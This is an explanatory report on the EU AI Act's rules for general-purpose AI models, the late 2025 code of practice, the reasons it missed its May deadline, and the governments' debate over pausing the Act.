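# The missed May 2025 deadline for the EU's general-purpose AI code and the calls to pause the AI Act

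## What the AI Act required, and by which date

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, signed it on 13 June 2024, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. EU Monitor's *Regulation 2024/1689* (2024) lists four steps in which its provisions were originally due to take effect, from 2 February 2025 to 2 August 2027. The rules for the large models behind products such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude applied from 2 August 2025.

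The AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI are short and general, so the Act also provided for a code of practice to spell them out. The code was due on 2 May 2025 and came late. *The European Union's AI code of practice* (Marcelin and Apraxine, 2025), a briefing for members of the European Parliament, reports that several European industries called for a pause in the Act's implementation. Much of the argument depended on when each obligation began and whether a late code changed any of them.

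### Models, providers and systemic risk

The Act distinguishes AI systems from AI models. A system is a working product, such as a chatbot or a program that sorts job applications, and a model is the trained component inside it. High-risk AI systems, which are used in a listed sensitive area or built into a regulated product, have their own duties and deadlines, and legislators have since postponed those deadlines. The code of practice covers only models.

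Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different downstream products. This definition gives a company little to measure, but the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer a rule of thumb. A model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer) and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. Training a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data takes roughly this much computation. There are exceptions in both directions. For example, a model that can only transcribe speech falls outside the definition even at 10²⁴ FLOP, because its task is narrow. The Commission published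 the guidelines on 18 July 2025, with a different threshold from the one it had put out for consultation in April, so in May and June a company whose model was near the threshold could not be sure whether it qualified.

A provider is the company, public body or person that develops such a model, or has another party develop it, and places it on the EU market under its own name, whether for money or free of charge. Placing a model on the market means making it available in the EU for the first time, either as a download or through a programming interface, which lets customers' software send requests to the model. A provider based outside the EU has the same duties and must also appoint a representative inside it. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a firm that adapts somebody else's model becomes a provider only if the adaptation uses more than a third of the computing power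 that went into the original. Most companies that build on a model therefore fall outside this part of the law.

General-purpose models with systemic risk carry extra duties. A model falls into this category if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Under Article 51, it is presumed to do so once its training compute passes 10²⁵ FLOP, a hundred times the threshold for an ordinary general-purpose model. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching that level, or of learning that it will. The provider can argue that its model is an exception, but the extra duties still apply while the Commission decides. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less compute.

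### What Articles 53 and 55 demand

Article 53, which the European Commission publishes online, applies to every provider of a general-purpose model and sets four main duties. The provider must keep technical documentation on how it trained, tested and evaluated the model, and give it to the authorities on request. It must give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do. It must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes respecting the wishes of rightsholders who have reserved their works. It must also publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content it used for training. Providers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties if they publish the weights, the architecture and information on use, unless the model has systemic risk.

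Article 55 applies only to models with systemic risk. Providers must evaluate these models, including by adversarial testing, which means deliberately trying to make them misbehave. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, report serious incidents to the authorities without undue delay, and protect the models and the hardware they run on against theft and misuse.

These two articles leave many compliance questions open, such as how much detail a training summary needs and how much testing is enough. Verfassungsblog's *The GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), a legal commentary from the week after the code came out, describes the obligations as "subject to considerable vagueness".

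### What the code is for

The code of practice turns the two articles into specific measures that a provider can adopt. Signing is voluntary, but the duties the code explains apply to all these providers, whether or not they sign. Signing gives a provider a recognised way to show that it complies. Under Article 53(4), a provider that has not signed, and has no European technical standard to follow instead, must "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance". According to the European Commission, such a provider has to argue that its own methods are good enough, and the Commission then judges whether they are.

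Signing the code gives a provider limited protection. A provider that follows a harmonised standard, meaning a technical standard from one of the European standards bodies, has a presumption of conformity, which means the authorities initially assume that it complies. No such standard existed for general-purpose models in 2025, and Marcelin and Apraxine expected to wait "a few years" for one. A code carries no such presumption, as a recital in the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law that later amended the AI Act, confirms. Signing does offer a modest advantage if a provider is fined, because the European Commission's *Article 101*, the provision on fines, obliges the Commission to take commitments made in a code into account when it sets the amount.

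Two bodies had roles in producing the code. The AI Office is the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models; it organised the drafting and could invite providers to take part and to sign. The AI Board consists of one representative from each member state and advises on the Act. Article 56(6), as it stood in 2025, made the AI Office and the Board jointly responsible for monitoring how well signatories achieve the code's objectives, and for the adequacy assessment. In that assessment they had to judge whether the code covers the obligations in Articles 53 and 55, and publish their judgement. This was more than a formality, because the Commission's position is that providers can rely on a code only once it has passed the assessment. (Since July 2026 the Commission has made the assessment itself, taking "utmost account" of the Board's opinion.)

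In 2025 the Commission could also approve a code through an implementing act, which would give the code general validity across the EU. An implementing act is a binding measure that the Commission adopts under powers given to it by a law, with oversight from a committee of national experts. The 2026 amendment removed the power to approve codes this way, on the ground that a code has too little legal effect to need such approval.

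### Article 56(9), clause by clause

Article 56(9) sets the deadline. The wording here comes from *Article 56 Codes of Practice*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the text in force in 2025.

The paragraph opens with "Codes of practice shall be ready at the latest by 2 May 2025." This sentence doesn't specify who must prepare the codes or define "ready". The paragraph later treats finalising a code and finding it adequate as separate matters, so "ready" more likely means that the text is finished, with its adequacy still to be assessed.

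The paragraph then assigns a duty to a specific body for the only time. The AI Office "shall take the necessary steps", and the only step mentioned is inviting providers to adhere to the code. This is a duty to make an effort, so the AI Office could organise the drafting, press everyone involved to hurry, and still have no finished text by the deadline.

Under the second half of the paragraph, if a code "cannot be finalised" by 2 August 2025, or if the AI Office finds it inadequate, the Commission "may provide, by means of implementing acts, common rules" for carrying out Articles 53 and 55. These binding rules would have replaced the voluntary code. They would also have had to pass the examination procedure, which Marcelin and Apraxine explain in connection with approving a code. In that procedure, the committee of national experts can reject the Commission's draft by a qualified majority.

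Under that clause the Commission "may" impose common rules, so it was also free not to. The duties would then still have applied, with no official guide to them. The legislators anticipated this in Recital 117, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, which allows companies to comply by alternative adequate means "if codes of practice or harmonised standards are not available". On the natural reading, the condition for imposing common rules could be met only on 2 August, the day the duties began, so without a code, providers would have spent at least some weeks with obligations and no common rules.

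Article 56(9) sets no consequence for missing the 2 May deadline, and the fines in Article 101 apply to model providers, not to the AI Office or the Commission. The provision that set the deadline was not yet applicable in May, because Article 56 belongs to Chapter V of the Act, which began to apply on 2 August 2025. Article 113, which fixes the dates of application, does not delay any duty until the code is ready. The late code therefore gave companies less time to prepare but did not change their duties or when those duties applied.

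### When the duties bind and when the Commission can fine

The AI Act set separate dates for when the code should be ready, when a duty starts to bind (the application date), and when the Commission can start to investigate and fine (the enforcement date). In 2025 people often confused the application and enforcement dates.

| Date | What happens | Provision |
|---|---|---|
| 2 May 2025 | The code should be ready | Article 56(9) |
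| 2 August 2025 | Duties begin to bind providers of new models; the Commission may impose common rules if no adequate code exists | Articles 113(b) and 56(9) |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can investigate and fine providers of new models | Articles 113 and 101 |
| 2 August 2027 | Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 must comply | Article 111(3) |

Under the original text of the AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 113*, the Act applies from 2 August 2026 by default. One exception brings Chapter V, which contains the duties on models, and Chapter XII, on penalties, forward to 2 August 2025, but "with the exception of Article 101". Article 101 covers fines for providers of general-purpose models, so those fines apply only from 2 August 2026, a year after the duties.

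The powers to investigate are in Articles 88 to 93, which belong to a chapter that is not on the list of exceptions. Simmons & Simmons' *Enforcement of the EU AI Act* (2025), a law firm's note from March 2025, concluded that the AI Office could not investigate before August 2026 either. The firm was disputing widespread reports, and a statement in earlier Commission guidelines, that the rules on enforcement and penalties would apply from August 2025. Its reading fits the text better, and the Commission's later announcements give the same date. When the code came out, the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* put the start of enforcement at one year after the rules began to apply for new models, and two years after for existing ones.

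Once its power to impose fines takes effect, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for an intentional or negligent infringement. It can impose the same fine on a provider that withholds information or refuses access to a model for evaluation. Before imposing a fine, it must send the provider its preliminary findings and hear the reply. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

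The obligations were still binding between August 2025 and August 2026, although nobody could yet punish a breach. A provider that published no training summary for a new model in December 2025, for example, was breaking the law. Article 101 requires the Commission to consider how long an infringement lasted when setting a fine, but does not specify whether months before August 2026 count.

Providers of models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply with the Act under Article 111(3), which Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces. The 2026 amendment did not change this date or the others in the table.

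### Two models, two days apart

Suppose a provider releases one model in the EU on 1 August 2025 and another, from a separate training run, on 3 August.

If a general-purpose AI model was placed on the market on 1 August 2025, one day before the cut-off, its provider has until 2 August 2027 to prepare the documentation, apply a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. If the model has systemic risk, the provider has until the same date to meet the testing and incident reporting duties in Article 55. The Commission cannot enforce any of these duties for that model before then.

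The model of 3 August gets no transition period. All four duties of Article 53 bind its provider from the day of release, together with those of Article 55 if the model has systemic risk. The Commission can investigate and fine from 2 August 2026, a day short of a year later. Two days between releases thus make a difference of almost two years in when the provider must comply. (A release on 2 August itself would fall under the same rule as one on 3 August, since Article 111(3) covers only models placed on the market before that date.)

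The separate training run matters here because the European Commission's guidelines treat everything a provider does to a model after the large initial training run as part of the same model's life. On that view, if the 3 August release were only a fine-tuned version of the 1 August model, it would not be a new model, and the 2027 date should cover it too. The guidelines are not legally binding, though in practice they bind the Commission, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. They also came out just fifteen days before the cut-off, which left providers little time to plan a release around them.

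The longer period is less useful than it looks for a company that keeps releasing models. The provider in the example needs a copyright policy by 3 August 2025 anyway, and the Commission accepts a single policy for all of a provider's models. But the provider has to draw up separate documentation and training summaries for each model.

Under the Act's timetable, this provider would have had the finished code from 2 May. The AI Office and the Board then had 92 days, until 2 August, to complete the adequacy assessment. In the same period, the provider had to read the code, decide whether to sign, and put the measures in place for its next release.

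## How the May deadline was missed

### The drafting calendar

The AI Office originally planned to finish the code slightly before the legal deadline. The European Commission's call for participants at the end of July 2024 set out three rounds of drafting and a closing meeting in April 2025 to present the final text. The Commission appointed thirteen independent experts to chair the work and write the drafts. Nearly 1,000 people attended the online opening session on 30 September, according to the European Commission's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024).

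The drafts soon ran late. The European Commission expected to share the first one in the week of 4 November, according to its *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers in Code of Practice drafting* (2024), but the experts published it on 14 November. The second followed on 19 December, and the third was due in the week of 17 February, according to the Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024). The third draft came out on 11 March, about three weeks late, and participants had until 30 March to comment in writing.

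That left the experts 33 days to write the final text. In the previous round they had needed 55 days, from the close of written comments on 15 January to the publication of the third draft. The 2 May deadline was already doubtful by the end of March, unless the last revision was going to be much lighter. The European Commission had also become less definite about the date. On 11 March, its *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) said the code "should be ready in May". On 29 March, the timeline on its *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page gave the final version's date as "from May 2025", with a note that dates could change.

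On 22 April, ten days before the deadline, the Commission opened a consultation on its guidelines for general-purpose models and gave two different dates for the code. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *Commission seek AI guideline guidance* (2025), the Commission aimed in the consultation document to publish the guidelines and the code by May or June. In its accompanying press release, *Commission seeks input to clarify rules for general-purpose AI models* (2025), it expected both "ahead of August 2025".

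Around the start of May, the AI Office repeated the later date in a notice to everyone taking part in the drafting. On 2 May, the day of the deadline, *AI model providers get confirmation of delays to EU code of practice* (Bertuzzi, 2025), from the regulatory news service MLex, reported that OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and other providers had confirmation of the delay and might wait a couple more months. According to Stieffatre's *European Commission postpones publication of 'General-Purpose AI Code of Practice'*, the Commission gave participants no exact date.

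On 12 May, Lucilla Sioli, the head of the AI Office, promised the code "before the summer", which meant July, according to *AI model providers to see EU code of practice in July* (Newman, 2025). *EU executive pushes on with AI models code of practice* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that by 10 June the target was the first week of July. The Commission missed that target too, by a few days.

### Longer consultations and the guidelines

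In its notice, quoted in LexisNexis' *EU AI Act* (2025), a legal news item of 7 May, the AI Office gave two reasons for the delay. One was "prioritising extended feedback cycles (as requested by all stakeholders)", and the other was to give people four weeks to answer the consultation on the guidelines. The next day, an AI Office official told Euronews that the delay was due to requests to keep the consultations open longer than planned (Kroet, *US companies still engaging with AI Code despite Trump, says EU official*).

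The claim that "all stakeholders" wanted more time may be an exaggeration, but participants on opposite sides had complained about the pace. CCIA Europe, a trade association for large technology companies, objected in *EU's GPAI Code* (2024) that people had only ten days to review the first draft, instead of the two weeks originally planned for written comments. It urged the Commission to give participants enough time. *Coded for Privileged Access*, an April 2025 investigation by the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, reports that the European Writers' Council complained about a "rushed procedure" to Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible. The Council wanted stricter copyright rules than the technology companies did.

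The extra time for feedback explains only part of the delay. Participants had 27 days, over Christmas, to comment on the second draft and 19 days to comment on the third. That was 18 days more in total than the original plan allowed, but the code came out 69 days late. After 30 March the AI Office announced no further round of written comments. STM, an association of publishers, was still waiting for details of one when it wrote *Lobbying intensifies on EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* after the postponement. The AI Office may have counted less formal exchanges as feedback, but its notice did not describe any.

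The consultation on the guidelines closed on 22 May, twenty days after the code was due. The AI Act did not require the Commission to finish the guidelines first, so the consultation could delay the code only if the Commission wanted the two texts to match or to appear together. It had a sensible reason to want that, because the guidelines settle whom the code addresses. But the Commission chose when to start the consultation. On 11 March it announced that it would publish the guidelines "in due time", then waited six weeks before asking for comments. In July it published the code eight days before the guidelines, so by then it can't have considered joint publication essential.

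### Company support and American pressure

Bertuzzi's report of 2 May also attributed the delay to work on aligning the code with the guidelines, consistent with the AI Office's account. Bertuzzi added that the Commission wanted to secure the support of the major AI companies while the US government was pressing it to back down, a reason the AI Office's notice did not mention. Newman repeated this explanation ten days later.

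The Commission had good reason to seek that support, because a voluntary code has little effect if the main providers refuse to sign it. Joel Kaplan, Meta's global policy chief, said in February that the company would not sign the version then under discussion. In March the law firm Slaughter and May noted in *AI Act's new GPAI code out finally* that several large providers had rejected the second draft and that industry bodies still had serious objections to the third. Haeck (2025) concluded in the POLITICO article *EU sails past deadline to tame AI models amid vocal US opposition* that the code's success depended on signatures from Meta, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral.

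Bertuzzi reported on 10 June that the Commission was holding bilateral talks with leading companies that week to win their support. This makes the MLex explanation more plausible, although the Commission could have missed the deadline for other reasons and then used the extra weeks to negotiate.

Bloomberg Law's *Trump Administration Pressures Europe to Ditch AI Rulebook* (2025) reported on 26 April that the US Mission to the EU had written that month to the Commission and several European governments to oppose the code in its current form. A person quoted in The Star's reprint of the story, *US pressures Europe to ditch AI rulebook* (2025), said the Mission had also asked the EU to pause the AI Act's implementation until it had dealt with American concerns. The letter came too late to explain the slow third draft, and nobody has shown whether it reached the Commission before 22 April, when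 officials first wrote "ahead of August 2025", or affected that decision.

The AI Office official who spoke to Euronews saw no sign that American companies were "pulling back because of a change in the administration". That remark about the companies leaves open whether the Commission delayed the code because of pressure from the US government or because it needed more time to persuade companies that were still taking part.

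### Arguments over the scope of the code

CCIA Europe blamed the delay on the content of the drafts. Boniface de Champris, its senior policy manager, told Haeck that "months" had been spent debating matters beyond the AI Act's agreed scope, including a proposal that legislators had explicitly rejected. The association had made a similar complaint about the second draft in December, saying the experts had revived two ideas that legislators had rejected: mandatory external assessment and different treatment for smaller and larger developers.

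The drafts caused long arguments. Marcelin and Apraxine write that none of the first three satisfied the participants. CCIA Europe blamed the lost time on the people who proposed strict measures, but the companies' own demands for weaker ones also took time to settle. Google and Microsoft, for example, asked in identical wording for large-scale illegal discrimination to become an optional risk, according to lobby papers that Corporate Europe Observatory obtained. The experts made that change in the third draft. A group of lawmakers, including Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead negotiator on the AI Act, then opposed it.

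The copyright provisions changed in a similar way. The second draft would have required providers to carry out "copyright due diligence" on datasets obtained from others. The third only required them to "make reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information" about such datasets. A broad coalition of rightsholders objected, and Spain was among the governments that asked for a comprehensive revision, according to STM. The experts had thus made concessions to the companies in March, which drew strong objections from the other side less than two months before the deadline.

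Haeck has a better explanation for these disputes, which is that legislators failed to settle some of the hardest questions about general-purpose models when they negotiated the AI Act, and left them to a voluntary code. The thirteen experts therefore had to reopen political arguments in a technical document, with a fixed deadline and no power to impose a compromise. If Haeck is right, some delay was likely no matter which side pushed hardest.

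CCIA Europe's claim that months were lost is hard to check because neither the association nor the Commission has published how long each dispute took. The extra time did not resolve every dispute. CCIA Europe still objected to the code's rules on external evaluation when the code came out (CCIA Europe, *AI Act*, 2025).

### The complaint about privileged access

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl argued that large technology companies had "structural advantages" throughout the drafting and used them to weaken the code. Their main evidence was a series of separate workshops where model providers could talk directly to the experts who chaired the working groups. Fifteen of the reported invitees, nearly half the total, were American companies.

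About 350 other organisations had to rely on the working groups and plenary meetings. Participants submitted questions in advance through an online platform and could vote for each other's. They could not unmute themselves during the meetings, and there was no chat. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft. A participant from the rights organisation Article 19 said officials told them then that only minor changes were still possible.

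Thomas Regnier, a European Commission spokesman, rejected the allegation, saying that nobody had received "structural favouring" and that all participants could engage "through the same channels" (Kroet, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*). The second statement is hard to reconcile with the Commission's July 2024 call, which offered providers dedicated workshops "in addition to their Plenary participation" because the code was chiefly addressed to them. Providers therefore had a channel that others lacked, and the Commission had announced this from the start.

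It is less clear whether this was unfair. The companies would have to carry out the measures, so the experts needed to know what was technically possible, and CCIA Europe pointed out that providers made up only 5% of the roughly 1,000 participants. The Commission had also promised to share minutes of the workshops with everyone, which would have reduced the advantage, but Corporate Europe Observatory's sources said participants never received them. If so, this is the most serious part of the complaint, because the Commission had treated the minutes as the safeguard for holding separate meetings.

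In June the two groups took a related complaint to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. It concerned consultancies that the Commission had hired to support the drafting. Kroet (2025) reported in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* that one of them, Wavestone, had helped deploy Microsoft's AI assistant in French companies and had won a Microsoft partner award. Another, Intellera, belonged to Accenture, which earns substantial revenue from generative AI services. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom the campaigners consulted, thought such ties might compromise the consultants' interests but did not automatically amount to a conflict of interest. Insiders said that much of the consultants' work was organising meetings and collecting questions, but that the consultants also reviewed or summarised written comments.

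In a further allegation about the delay, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) wrote on 30 June in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that the Commission had given a few leading American companies bilateral meetings and exclusive access to the latest text. Paul Nemitz is a former Commission director, and Amin Oueslati works at The Future Society, which had publicly commented on the code. Bertuzzi's report of 10 June supports the claim about meetings but describes companies as still "in the dark" about the copyright parts. Both accounts can be true if the companies had seen other chapters, or saw the copyright chapter later in June.

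Unequal access helps explain the missed deadline only if the Commission held back the text to keep negotiating with those companies, as MLex's account suggests.

### Which explanations fit together

Most of these explanations are compatible. Disputes over copyright and systemic risk gave participants more to say about each draft, which lengthened the consultations and slowed the revisions. The disputes also made large companies reluctant to sign, which gave the Commission a reason to keep talking to them. CCIA Europe and Corporate Europe Observatory disagree about whether the drafts were too strict or too weak, but both describe two sides fighting over the text until the end.

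The dates suggest that an overambitious schedule caused much of the delay. The third draft was already late before the US Mission's letter became public and before the consultation on the guidelines began, and the experts then had little time for the last revision. The delay after 2 May is harder to explain, because published sources do not show whether the experts had a nearly finished text by then, or how much of the following ten weeks was spent on the guidelines and how much on winning signatures. Internal drafts and records of the bilateral meetings could clarify this.

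### What the delay changed for providers

The delay did not change the date the rules would start to apply to new models, 2 August 2025. *European Commission hints at delaying the AI Act* (2025), a law firm's blog post published on Inside Global Tech on 12 June, still listed that date but described the timetable for future duties as now uncertain.

The table shows how many days each target would have left providers to prepare if the code had appeared on the last day the target allowed.

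| When the target was current | Target for the final code | Days left before 2 August |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | April 2025 | 94 |
| Deadline in the AI Act | 2 May 2025 | 92 |
| 11 March 2025 | May | 63 |
| 22 April, consultation document | May or June | 33 |
| 22 April, press release; repeated around 1 May | Ahead of August | 2 |
| 12 May | July | 2 |
| 10 June | First week of July | 26 |

Providers could begin preparing from the third draft, issued in March. It contained two commitments for all providers, on transparency and copyright, and sixteen on safety and security for providers of models with systemic risk. It also included a model documentation form that companies could start to fill in. But the experts had changed important measures between the second and third drafts, so a company that built its procedures around the third draft risked having to redo them. This was a particular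 problem for copyright, because even the companies in bilateral talks did not know in June what the final measures would be.

Other documents that providers needed were also late. The Commission had planned to adopt a template for the public summary of training data in the second quarter of 2025, but Verfassungsblog still listed it as missing on 16 July. The guidelines were also unfinished. In the April consultation, the Commission proposed a threshold of 10²² FLOP for general-purpose models, a tenth of the final one. Under that proposal, a company that had trained a text model with 5 × 10²² FLOP would have had to prepare for the duties, and would have learned only in mid-July that they probably did not apply.

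The delay also left less time for the adequacy assessment. The AI Office official told Euronews that the Commission wanted to know "by August" whether the institutions accepted the code. Because the text was expected in July, the AI Office and the AI Board would have to assess it while providers were deciding whether to sign. A provider might therefore have to decide before knowing whether the code would count as a way to comply. A pause in the AI Act itself was already formally under discussion on 10 June, when Bertuzzi reported that the Commission was pressing ahead for August.

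## How governments took up the idea of a pause

Officials called the proposed pause "stop the clock", taking the name and the method from a corporate sustainability law the EU had passed in April 2025. A stop-the-clock law postpones the dates from which an already adopted law applies and leaves any changes to its content for later.

### The sustainability precedent

The model for a pause was the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Directive (EU) 2025/794* (2025). It gave large companies that had not yet begun sustainability reporting, and smaller listed companies, two more years to start. It also delayed the first stage of the EU's due-diligence rules by a year. Those rules require large companies to find and address harm to people and the environment in their own operations and those of their business partners. The Commission had proposed the directive alongside a second one that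 would simplify both sets of rules. According to the Council of the EU's press release *Simplification* (2025), the pause would give legislators time to agree on those changes.

A pause of this kind goes through the same stages as other EU laws. Only the Commission can propose it, and Parliament and the Council must then adopt an identical text. The new dates apply once the law is published in the EU's Official Journal and enters into force.

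The Commission proposed the sustainability pause on 26 February 2025. On 20 March the European Council of heads of state or government asked legislators to adopt it by June at the latest, and the Council of ministers endorsed the text six days later. On 1 April Parliament voted by 427 to 221, with 14 abstentions, to use its urgent procedure, according to the European Parliament's *Sustainability and due diligence*. The law firm Ashurst's *EU Parliament adopts Stop-the-clock Omnibus Proposal and process to simplify ESRS starts* (2025) explains that this vote let the proposal skip the committee stage. Two days later Parliament passed the pause by 531 votes to 69, according to ESG Dive.

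Parliament and the Council were able to move this quickly because they took two shortcuts. They kept the Commission's text unchanged, which Agence Europe's *EU Council adopts 'Stop the clock' directive* (2025) gives as the reason for the rapid adoption. They also used an exception for urgent cases to waive the eight weeks that national parliaments normally have to examine a draft. Those eight weeks would have lasted until 23 April, a week after the directive appeared in the Official Journal.

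The second directive, on content, moved much more slowly. On 21 June, 115 days after the Commission proposed it, the member states' representatives had still not approved a mandate to negotiate with Parliament (Council of the EU, *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2025).

A closer parallel to the AI Act was a pause to the EU's due diligence rules for batteries, which was going through the institutions at the same time. From 18 August 2025, battery makers were due to carry out due diligence on their raw materials and have independent bodies verify their work. Member states were taking longer than expected to designate those bodies, and the industry schemes that would have made the task easier were not ready. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU therefore moved the date to 18 August 2027 in *Regulation (EU) 2025/1561* (2025). They also moved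 the deadline for the Commission's guidelines on these duties from February 2025 to July 2026. According to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Simplification*, the Commission had proposed the pause on 21 May as part of a larger package of simplifications.

| Stage | Sustainability pause | Days since proposal | Battery pause | Days since proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commission proposal | 26 February | 0 | 21 May | 0 |
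| Parliament's vote on the text | 3 April | 36 | 10 July | 50 |
| Council's adoption | 14 April | 47 | 18 July | 58 |
| Publication | 16 April | 49 | 30 July | 70 |
| Entry into force | 17 April | 50 | 31 July | 71 |

The battery pause took three weeks longer than the sustainability pause, although legislators waived the eight-week wait for both. It is the better guide to how an AI pause would have worked because it changed a regulation, and the AI Act is also a regulation. Regulations apply directly in every member state, so changing a date in one is enough. The sustainability directive, by contrast, required member states to adjust their national laws by the end of 2025.

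### From press reports to the ministers' agenda

The first report that the Commission might do the same for AI came on 26 May. *EU Commission eyes pausing AI Act's entry into application* (Bertuzzi, 2025) gave three reasons for a pause: controversy around the code of practice, growing resistance from industry, and delays to technical standards. The Commission had not confirmed the plan. According to Bertuzzi, the pause would allow time for targeted amendments to simplify the Act. This would have followed the approach taken with the sustainability rules, of postponing first and rewriting afterwards.

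On 4 June the law firm DLA Piper wrote in *The European Commission considers pause on AI Act's entry into application* (2025) that no formal plan for a pause existed. It expected a pause to mainly affect the provisions due to apply in August 2026, including those on high-risk systems. The European standards bodies had planned to finish the standards for these rules by August 2025, a year before the rules were due to apply. They now expected to finish well into 2026, which would leave companies little time to use the standards.

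By then Poland had put the idea in writing. As holder of the Council's rotating presidency in the first half of 2025, it had spent the spring collecting suggestions for simplifying EU digital law. The Council of the EU's *Outcomes of the discussions on simplification activities in the digital field* (2025), a ten-page note of 2 June, presents the results. In one row of a long table, it suggests reusing the sustainability mechanism to postpone a law's application "if compliance tools like standards are not available", and gives the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products, as examples. The note doesn't mention general-purpose models or the code, and it doesn't propose a length for the delay.

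The next day, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *Poland puts pausing enforcement of the AI Act on EU ministers' table* that Poland had proposed the delay. But the note attributes the ideas to stakeholders, favours those that several groups had mentioned, and offers them only "for further analysis". Those stakeholders were largely from industry. The presidency's main event, a round table on 10 April, brought together Commission officials and thirteen business groups, including BusinessEurope, DigitalEurope and the American Chamber of Commerce to the EU. When the ministers met, however, Poland's representative promoted the idea of a delay himself.

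### The ministers' meeting of 6 June

The telecommunications ministers met in Luxembourg on 6 June. In the public session, Dariusz Standerski, Poland's deputy minister of digital affairs, argued for using the mechanism to pause or postpone certain parts of the AI Act, according to Agence Europe's *Henna Virkkunen does not rule out delay in implementation of certain parts*. Poland had put its note on the agenda as information under "any other business", so the ministers had nothing to vote on, though several gave their views.

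Czechia went furthest. Andrews reports in *Support for AI Act pause grows but parameters still unclear* that its deputy minister of industry and trade, Jan Kavalirek, wanted a two-year delay to every part of the Act that did not yet apply, to give private companies more time to meet such large and complex requirements. Taken literally, this would have delayed the duties on general-purpose models until August 2027. Germany was open to an extension, Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *EU's Virkkunen doesn't 'rule out' postponing parts of the AI Act*.

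Spain supported simplification but warned against using it to deregulate. Its digital minister, Óscar López, said, "It's not about stopping any clock, it's about synchronizing our clocks." It is unclear from the remark whether Spain wanted the guidance to come sooner or some of the duties to come later.

Commissioner Henna Virkkunen told the ministers that the EU should keep open the option of postponing "some parts" of the Act if standards and guidelines were late, according to Andrews. She did not name the parts. In the same speech, she complained that the debate had already created uncertainty and made companies less willing to take part in the process. This is a drawback of discussing a pause in public, because a company that expects a delay has less reason to pay for compliance now.

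At the press conference afterwards, Virkkunen was more reassuring. She expected the code within weeks and promised that guidelines and standards would come before the provisions they explained took effect, as the law firm Pinsent Masons reports in *Ideas to simplify EU digital rulebook put to law makers*. If the Commission kept that promise, the condition for a postponement would not be met. The same day, the Commission opened a consultation on the high-risk rules, and the consultation document showed that it was considering changing them. The simplification proposals were due in the autumn.

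Michael McNamara, an Irish liberal who co-chaired the European Parliament's group monitoring the Act, asked what Virkkunen intended to postpone and for how long, according to AzVision's *EU's waffle on artificial intelligence law creates huge headache* (2025), a reprint of a Politico article. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green who had helped negotiate the Act, opposed any pause. She thought companies would be slower to adopt AI as long as nobody checked whether the systems on sale were safe and worked well. She also objected that a delay would look like a concession to Donald Trump, whose government had asked for one. Tomasz Snażyk, who ran the Polish business group AI Chamber, said the EU should either impose the rules or stop the clock.

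The Commission may not have had an agreed position. Kai Zenner, head of office for the German MEP Axel Voss, told Andrews that Commission officials were contradicting one another in conversations with journalists and parliamentarians, and concluded that the Commission was "heavily divided". Voss and others had warned during the negotiations on the Act that its deadlines were too short, but Zenner thought the worst outcome would be for the EU to appear to give up its plans at the first sign of opposition.

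### Poland's conditions

Standerski opposed an unconditional pause in an interview published on 11 June, *EU AI models rules should be delayed if code not ready* (Bertuzzi, 2025). He said any delay should depend on whether the compliance tools, including the standards for high-risk systems and the code for general-purpose models, were ready when the matching duties began. From his conversations with other governments, he believed they also wanted conditions and did not want to freeze the law. He asked how governments were supposed to bring in the general-purpose rules at home without the code.

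Standerski also saw the main weakness of a delay, that it could slow the work it was meant to wait for. European standards bodies write the technical standards with experts from industry, and a company that doesn't want the rules has less reason to hurry if they can't apply until the standards are finished. He said some people feared that if the date depended on the tools being ready, it would never come, while others expected everyone to be in the same position after a fixed postponement of, say, six months. He had no answer to these objections and called for long discussions.

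One option is to combine the two, so that the duties begin when the tools are ready but no later than a fixed date. Standerski did not propose this in the interview. A final date would limit what anyone could gain by stalling, but companies might still have to comply without the tools if the work ran late.

Standerski also acknowledged a timing problem with the general-purpose rules, because the duties would begin in August and the Commission planned to propose its amendments only in the last quarter of the year. As a stopgap, he suggested that the Commission informally agree not to take member states to the Court of Justice for failing to implement the law.

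This promise to governments would have done little for the providers, whose duties would have stayed in place. The Commission can sue a government that does not meet its obligations under EU law, but Articles 53 and 55 place their duties on companies, which the Commission supervises itself. The promise could have helped countries that were late with their own tasks under the Act. Some had not yet chosen a lead regulator, according to Andrews.

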